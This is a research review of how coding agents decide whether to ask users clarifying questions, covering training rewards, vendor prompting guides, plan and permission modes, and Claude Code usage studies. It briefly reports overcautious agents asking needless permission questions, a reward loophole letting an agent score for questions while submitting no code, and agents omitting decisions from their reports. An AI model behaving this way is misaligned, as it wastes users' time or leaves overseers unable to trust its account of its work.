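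The test used 250 shortened issues. A simulated user answered all the questions before the coding agent started work. The table includes versions of Clariti with parts of the training removed.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved | Answerable questions | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – |
| Clariti, imitation only | 24.2% | 38.2% | 1.5 |
| Clariti, without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 34.1% | 2.5 |
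| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| Clariti, without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 39.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 36.9% | 5.1 |
| Clariti, full training | 36.8% | 37.3% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, complete issue given | 41.6% | – | – |

Clariti's questions recovered 75% of the performance lost to the missing information, and GPT-5's recovered 69%. That difference is only three issues, so the more important result is that Clariti did about as well with 41% fewer questions. Part of this reduction might be possible without training. GPT-5's prompt called for "a limited number" of questions without specifying a maximum, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test a version capped at three.

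The answerability scores are low for every model. On average, the user could answer only about one of Clariti's three questions. The scores also don't explain which versions did well. Removing the answerability stage cut the success rate by 12 points, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its prompt. But GPT-5 Nano had an almost identical answerability score, asked twice as many questions and had a success rate 5 points higher. The imitation-only version had a higher answerability score than the fully trained one, but solved barely more issues than an agent with no answers. The training stages changed what the model asked, but the test doesn't show why some of those changes helped.

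The training and test issues came from different projects, and GPT-5 replaced Qwen as the judge in the test. Both choices reduce the risk that Clariti merely learned to produce what the Qwen judge scored highly. The coding agent was a separate model that the training did not change, so the training could not reduce the agent's programming ability.

The separation also has a disadvantage, because Clariti writes all its questions before anyone opens the project. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found it weaker than GPT-5 at detecting gaps that require an understanding of the code. It would probably miss many of the gaps in HiL-Bench, since most of them appear only during the work.

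The reward has no fixed penalty per question. A weak question lowers the averages, but three good questions can score the same as one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention another approach, *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun et al., 2025), which optimises for a low burden on the user as well as success at the task. That is closer to the ask-or-guess rule, under which an agent asks a question only if the answer is worth the time it takes.

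### Rewarding the discovery of gaps

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent to do the whole task, from asking questions while it explores to producing the result. Each HiL-Bench task comes with a list of its gaps, so the harness can score each question as soon as the agent asks it. The team trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind.

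The training did not reward Ask-F1, the combined measure of useful and wasted questions, directly. Because Ask-F1 arrives only at the end of a run, it gives the model little indication of which question was good. Trinh and colleagues used this reward instead:

- 0.3 points for each question that targets a gap
- −0.1 points for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent asked about

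One relevant question therefore offsets three irrelevant ones, even before the final reward. In a task with four gaps, finding a new gap also adds 0.25 to the final reward, and the total of 0.55 offsets five irrelevant questions. The table compares the reward with Ask-F1 in such a task.

| Questions asked | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 relevant | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 4 relevant, 10 irrelevant | 1.2 − 1.0 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.44 |
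| 4 relevant | 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 | 1 |
| 4 relevant, 36 irrelevant | 1.2 − 3.6 + 1 = −1.4 | 0.18 |

Extreme over-asking still lowers an agent's net reward. But an agent that covers all four gaps and wastes ten questions earns slightly more reward than one that covers two gaps and wastes none. Under Ask-F1, the second agent scores much higher.

With these numbers, the agent gains on average from asking any question with more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. In the importer example, where a question takes the user 5 minutes and a missed gap takes 18, a question is worthwhile only if it has at least a 28% chance of concerning a real gap. The training therefore rewards some questions that would waste this user's time. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to about 0.21 would make the two thresholds equal.

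The reward also discourages the agent from asking several questions at once. The simulated human matches each message to at most one gap, so an agent that asks all four importer questions in one message gets credit for only one. A real user would spend less time answering all four together.

Finally, the reward gives no points for working code. An agent could collect the full 2.2 points for its questions and then submit nothing.

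### The gains and what transferred

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary on Scale AI's blog, reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Both precision and recall improved. The share of tasks solved within three attempts also rose, although the reward did not include it. This makes sense because an agent can rarely pass a HiL-Bench task without resolving all the gaps.

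The model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues consider this transfer their strongest evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it cannot resolve on its own.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the model may have learned to expect gaps in tasks of this kind and to look for them. Every task in both sets contained three to five gaps, and the agent always had the same tool for asking about them, so this lesson would help equally in both sets. The rise in precision suggests that the model learned more than to ask often, but irrelevant questions are easier to avoid when every task has several relevant ones available.

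The results also depend on only 30 test tasks and one simulated human. Each additional task solved adds 3.3 points to the pass rate. The same Llama model recognised relevant questions in both training and testing. It agreed well with human annotators, but part of the gain could still come from learning to phrase questions in ways that this Llama model tends to recognise. Testing with a different simulated human or with real developers would show how much of the gain remains.

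### When nothing is missing

Clariti and the HiL-Bench model were trained and tested only on incomplete requests, so their success doesn't show how often they would interrupt a user whose request is already clear.

The answer could determine whether training saves any time. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 requests have a gap only the user can fill, that a question takes 5 minutes, and that a missed gap wastes 18. An agent that never asks wastes 360 minutes. An agent that asks one question about every request and fixes all 20 gaps uses 500. An agent that detects every gap saves time over one that never asks only if it also asks about fewer than 65% of the 80 complete requests. Zhang and colleagues' model asked about roughly 53% of clear searches and missed many of the ambiguous ones.

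Both training methods could include complete requests with little change. In HiL-Bench, a task without gaps would offer no points for asking and still deduct 0.1 for each question, so the existing reward would train the agent not to ask. Clariti's redundancy stage already penalises questions about information in the issue, and much of what a model might ask about a complete issue would fall into that category. In one test case, GPT-5 wrote only unanswerable questions and Clariti asked none. But the published formulas divide by the number of questions, so a developer would have to define a score for asking none.

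Complete requests would also help test Trinh and colleagues' claim that the HiL-Bench model learned to recognise uncertainty. If the model asked as often about complete tasks as about damaged ones, it would have learned a habit of asking instead. Their claim would be much more convincing if the model stopped asking when tasks had no gaps.

All of these experiments trained open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are evidence of what training can do, but not of how companies train their commercial agents. GPT-5.5 asked about twice as many of the gaps in HiL-Bench's coding tasks as GPT-5.4 did. Training with a simulated user, better reasoning, or a change in OpenAI's preference data could each explain the improvement, and benchmark scores alone cannot show which is responsible.

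## Coding agents in use: their instructions, their question tools and their logs

Most programmers use coding agents inside commercial products, whose makers add their own instructions and question tools. Some of these instructions are public. Anthropic has also published statistics on how often Claude Code stops to consult its users in real work rather than in experiments.

### How OpenAI's advice changed with its models

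OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) includes a prompt for developers who want agents built on OpenAI's models to ask fewer clarifying questions. The prompt tells the model never to hand work back to the user because of uncertainty, and instead to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user afterwards.

An importer agent that followed this prompt would match customers by email and mention the choice in its report, so the user could correct it. But the prompt's reason for going ahead is that "you can always adjust later", which isn't true once the importer has overwritten a tax number. Elsewhere, the guide addresses part of this problem by recommending that an agent check with the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before deleting a file than before running a search. In the ask-or-guess rule, this means setting a higher R for deletion.

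OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* recommends the same prompt because GPT-5 "can be overly deferential". In 2025, then, OpenAI was helping developers with a model that consulted the user too readily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also keeps the advice for GPT-5.6, describe other tendencies:

| Model | Tendency that OpenAI describes | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
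| GPT-5 | Defers to the user too much | Assume, continue and document the assumption |
| GPT-5.2 | Can answer unclear requests with too much confidence | Ask one to three precise questions, or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions |
| GPT-5.6 | Can be proactive and persistent | Specify which ambiguities should trigger a question, and which actions need confirmation |
| GPT-6 Astra | Asks where earlier models would have assumed | Favour action, and finish the reversible work before asking |

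The guides for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra both offer prompts for developers who want the model to ask fewer questions. The newer GPT-6 Astra prompts allow more questions than the GPT-5 ones. They make an exception for destructive or irreversible actions, and they allow clarifying questions once the agent has prepared something concrete for the user to review.

For the importer, such an agent might write a version that matches customers by email, open a draft for review and then consult the user. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that the user's answer could still be useful at that point. But asking the user to approve the draft helps only if they notice the email rule in it. The agent would do much better to ask "I matched customers by email; should it be tax number?" than "Shall I merge this?"

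OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra tends to ask "non-blocking" questions, which let it keep working. A related feature lets the model work on other parts of a request while it waits for a tool's result. If a developer built the question tool this way, the agent could fix the importer's log while the user was in a meeting, then write the matching code after the answer arrived. This would eliminate much of the waiting time, though the user would still have to stop and reply.

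OpenAI doesn't back its descriptions with figures on how often its models ask questions, and its prompts are suggestions that outside developers may not use. The guides are better evidence of what OpenAI thinks developers will complain about than of how often its models ask.

### Benchmark prompts that rule out questions

The GPT-5 guide also includes prompts for several benchmarks. The prompt for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does through a command line, first tells the model it is "a deployed coding agent". It then tells the model not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, and to resolve ambiguity by choosing the most probable interpretation. The prompt for SWE-bench Verified describes the user as very patient and warns that hidden tests will check the work.

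These prompts make sense for a benchmark in which nobody can reply, but they complicate the argument that benchmarks teach models not to ask. An agent that asks no questions under the Terminal-Bench prompt may be following instructions, so its behaviour there would be weak evidence of habits from training. The near-identical wording of the benchmark prompt and the product advice shows that OpenAI wanted similar behaviour in both settings, but not that it used the prompt during training.

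### Cursor's reason for fewer interruptions

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tested GPT-5 before its release. According to the GPT-5 guide, Cursor's team found that the model occasionally stopped for clarification or for a decision about next steps, which slowed down longer tasks. They added to the prompt that the editor shows the agent's edits as proposed changes, which the user can reject, so the agent should "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan". The prompt also included an instruction to avoid asking for help with anything the agent could find out itself.

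The argument is sound for questions such as "Shall I start?", because the user will see the proposed edit soon anyway and can reject it with a click. It is weaker for the choice between email and tax number, because a user can read a tidy edit and accept it without noticing that choice. The guide reports that the prompt improved performance on longer tasks, but not whether users accepted more wrong assumptions as a result.

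### Planning modes and working modes

Several products now offer a separate mode for questions. *Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex's plan mode, in which the agent consults the developer and proposes a structured plan. The developer can approve, edit or reject the plan, and the agent begins changing files only after approval. Vaughan points out that only a prompt keeps the agent from editing during planning. Because the software does not block changes, he recommends working on a disposable branch when the stakes are high.

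Public copies of Codex's code preserve several versions of the planning instructions. Under *Plan prompt (#9877)*, the agent must search for facts about the project before asking about them, but it should ask about preferences and trade-offs early and not silently assume an answer. With these instructions, the importer agent would find the matching code itself and ask which field identifies a customer.

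A later version, *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, told the agent to "ask a lot, but never ask trivia" and suggested putting four to ten questions in each message. In *plan prompt (#9975)*, OpenAI replaced that suggestion with an instruction to use the question tool only for decisions that would materially change the plan, for important assumptions, and for information the agent could not discover by exploring.

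In February 2026, Codex's question tool, `request_user_input`, worked only in plan mode, according to *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex that includes OpenAI's notes on its changes. If the agent called it in the default mode, the software returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The agent could presumably still write a question as an ordinary message and end its turn, but OpenAI also strengthened the default prompt so that the agent would start work and make assumptions first.

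This arrangement works well if planning uncovers every important gap. HiL-Bench suggests that it often won't, because some gaps appear only after the agent starts work. Suppose the user approves a plan to match customers by tax number, and the agent later finds 200 customers without one. Under the February 2026 rules, the agent would no longer have a question tool to ask how to handle them. A thorough search during planning could prevent this, since the agent may read files and run harmless commands at that stage.

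*Collaboration Style* (2026), another instruction file in Codex's code, goes further in its instructions for Execute, a mode users can't select from the menu. When information is missing, the agent must make a sensible assumption, continue, and briefly state the assumption in its final message. If the user doesn't react to a suggestion, the agent should treat the suggestion as accepted.

The same file limits the agent to 60 seconds of research because the user is waiting. An agent under these instructions can't ask about tax numbers or search for long, so it has to rely on its first guess more than the ask-or-guess rule would recommend. A user who doesn't object to a line in the final report may not have read it. Since the mode is hidden, the file is evidence of an approach OpenAI wrote down, but not of how Codex behaves for most users.

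Other products use a similar division. GitHub (2026) introduced a plan mode in the command-line version of Copilot, its coding assistant, and a tool called `ask_user`, which the agent uses to confirm assumptions about a feature's scope and ask the user about design decisions before it writes any code. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* announces a plan mode for Google's command-line agent. All users can enter the mode with a keystroke or start every session in it. Claude Code also has a plan mode and a question tool, called `AskUserQuestion`. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents, notes that Claude Code asks for clarification as needed even when it can take many steps without approval.

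A planning mode lets users decide when to spend time on questions. But they have to choose the mode before they know whether their request has a gap, and the person who forgot about tax numbers is unlikely to think the importer needs a plan.

### Permission settings and unattended runs

Codex has a separate setting for when the agent asks for permission. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lists three options. With "untrusted", only commands known to be safe run without approval. With "on-request", the default, the model decides when to ask. With "never", the agent doesn't ask, which suits unattended runs.

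Turning off permission requests doesn't settle what the agent should do about missing information. In the cycle Bolin describes, Codex stops when the model writes a message without a tool call. If that message is a question and the run is unattended overnight, the user finds the question in the morning instead of finished work. A developer therefore has good reason to tell the agent to make assumptions and continue. They could reduce the risk of a wrong assumption by having the agent work on a separate branch and list its assumptions at the top of its report. The agent could also leave out the uncertain step, for example by fixing the importer but not running it on real customer data.

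Permission requests are also a poor safeguard against wrong assumptions when somebody is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. Auto mode removes many of these prompts. Among business customers who adopted it, auto-mode users submitted about 25% more code changes for review. However, more active programmers may have been more likely to choose auto mode, and the figure does not measure how many of the changes did what the user meant.

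### What Claude Code's logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study covered here of the questions coding agents ask in real use. It examines interactive sessions, in which a person works with Claude Code, and uses the turn as its unit. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

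Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude read each one with the surrounding session and gave a reason for the stop. Anthropic then grouped related reasons, and staff merged and renamed some of the groups. Privacy restrictions prevented the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand, but they compared the classifications with internal data where possible. Anthropic was studying its own product and using its own model to classify the stops. It acknowledges that relying on its own model and on data from one company are limitations.

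The study found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Its main text gives no percentages, but *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. Those figures are consistent with *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum repost of Anthropic's summary, which states that Claude asked more than twice as often as users interrupted.

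Claude asks more questions as tasks become more complex, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. But complex work probably also requires more passwords and more tests that only the user can run, so Claude could ask more questions even if it were no better at noticing gaps in a request.

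These were the most common reasons on each side:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical details or correct Claude | 32% |
| To find out how a test went or collect other diagnostic facts | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
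| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% category consists entirely of clarifying questions in the sense used here, but the largest category probably contains some too. For example, "I can match customers by email or by tax number; which do you want?" offers a choice that also resolves a gap in the request, while "I can write this as a loop or as one database query" offers a choice that most users would be happy to leave to the agent. If the other three categories contain no clarifying questions, such questions make up between 13% and 48% of Claude's stops.

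If Cosmic's 16.4% covers all of these reasons, and their mix is the same for complex goals, between 2% and 8% of turns on those goals ended with a clarifying question. Anthropic labels the measure "clarification questions", so it may already exclude some of the other stops, and the range would then be higher.

Claude may have failed to ask some useful questions, judging by the users' side of the table. Nearly a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. On the most complex goals, where users interrupted 7.1% of turns, that would be about 2.3% of turns. Claude may have been building on an assumption that a question would have prevented in some of those turns, and may have made an ordinary programming mistake in others.

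Interruptions depend on the user watching. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users also let Claude act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who work this way can catch visible errors, but they are less likely to notice when an importer runs smoothly and merges the wrong customers.

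In the study, Anthropic also makes a rare statement about training, saying that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. The argument that training discourages questions assumed that developers train agents in environments without a user, which may not fully hold for Claude. Anthropic does not describe the method, so Claude may still do much of its coding practice without a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low ask rate on damaged coding tasks shows that any such training had not made it ask reliably in that setting.

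### Who makes the decisions in a session

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures decisions rather than questions. It examines about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The study distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

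Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude made the other roughly 30% of decisions about what to do, but the figure does not separate those the user had delegated, approved or never noticed. If Claude matched customers by email without saying so, the classifier might record an execution decision or miss the choice. In Fang and colleagues' small trial, Claude Code's reports left out many decisions, which suggests that omissions are a real risk.

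The study also has some indirect evidence on incomplete requests. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, partly by how precise their directions were. Sessions with novices ended in verified success (success with evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

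Precise requests may be part of the reason. But expert users are also better at checking results and recovering from mistakes. In addition, the expertise rating and the judgement of success both came from the same transcript. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same users complete and incomplete versions of comparable tasks.

### Why the logs and the experiments differ

Anthropic's result on how often Claude asks questions is closer to Pu and colleagues' than it seems. In Cosmic's figures, only about one in six turns ended with a question, even on the most complex goals. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs on damaged coding tasks.

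The units also differ, because the experiment's rate is per run and the logs' rate is per turn. A single question splits a run into two turns, so in 100 turns with 16 questions, at most 84 turns can end with a finished result. If each result answers one request, at most about a fifth of requests led to a question. The rate in the logs is therefore slightly higher per request than per turn, so the difference in units does not explain why Claude asked more in the logs.

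Anthropic's broader definition of a question is a better explanation. Pu and colleagues' agents had a tool for asking about missing details, whereas Anthropic's clusters include requests for passwords and test results. The setting also differs, since the people in Anthropic's sample were at their computers, some had turned on plan mode, and the product was built for conversation. Anthropic's later study left out non-interactive use, which the company described as a substantial share of activity. Logs of overnight runs could look much more like the experiments.

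Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses activity data from Claude Code at other companies, found that the median session lasted one minute and that 95% lasted eight minutes or less. When a user gets a result that quickly, seeing a wrong first version may take less time than answering a question. Many tasks in the experiments take much longer, so the right rate of asking questions could be higher for them.

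The most important difference is that an experiment includes a list of what is missing. Suppose two agents each ask questions in 16 of 100 turns. One asks about 16 of the 20 gaps that only the user can fill, while the other asks only about variable names. Counting questions gives both agents the same score. Reading the questions would show that the second agent's were unhelpful, but finding the gaps that neither agent asked about would require knowing what the users wanted.

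Comparing how often Claude asks questions with how often users interrupt it doesn't show how many gaps in the instructions Claude misses either. Users interrupt only after spotting something wrong, so they will rarely interrupt an agent whose assumptions are hard to notice. Claude could ask twice as often as users interrupt and still miss most of the gaps.

### Complaints from practitioners

Some practitioners have complained that agents ask too little, and others that they ask too much. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a well-known version of the first complaint when he said that agents "don't ask humans, lack the right context, and try to one-shot everything" (quoted by Trinh and colleagues). This is one expert's impression of models several generations older than today's. It is consistent with the experiments on those models, but it doesn't show how often the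 problem occurs.

Trinh and colleagues go further, citing a failure rate of more than 90% for companies' agent pilots and calling silent, confident errors a key driver of it. Pilots can also fail because of cost, security, poor data or lack of interest from staff, so the failure rate alone can't show how many needed better questions.

*Recommend A, implement A* (2026), a programmer's rules for working with coding assistants, says that an assistant proposing to remove a feature has almost never established who depends on it, because that information usually isn't in the code. Searching harder would not help, so the assistant has to ask or guess. The rules also require the assistant to look for existing solutions in the project before inventing a new one, which would prevent a different kind of wrong assumption without taking up the user's time.

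Complaints about too many questions come mainly from vendors' own guides. OpenAI called GPT-5 overly deferential, and Cursor's team found the model's pauses disruptive. OpenAI now warns that GPT-6 Astra may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. It also says that repeating instructions such as "ask first" in a GPT-5.6 prompt can cause needless requests for approval.

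Both complaints can be true of the same agent. It might ask "Shall I continue?" three times while it builds the importer and never ask which field identifies a customer. The user would find it too cautious and still get the wrong code. Telling the agent not to ask questions would remove the interruptions, but would also make it less likely to ask about the customer field. A more precise instruction would be to continue reversible work without asking permission, and to ask when two readings of the request would produce different results for the user.

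Real transcripts could show how often each problem occurs. Some examples in Anthropic's later study come from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions, so researchers outside the company could examine the same kind of material. They could mark each point where the agent chose between interpretations, record whether it asked or stated its choice, and check whether the user later reversed that choice. This would miss mistakes that users never noticed, but it would give a minimum rate of rework from wrong assumptions, which a count of questions cannot provide.
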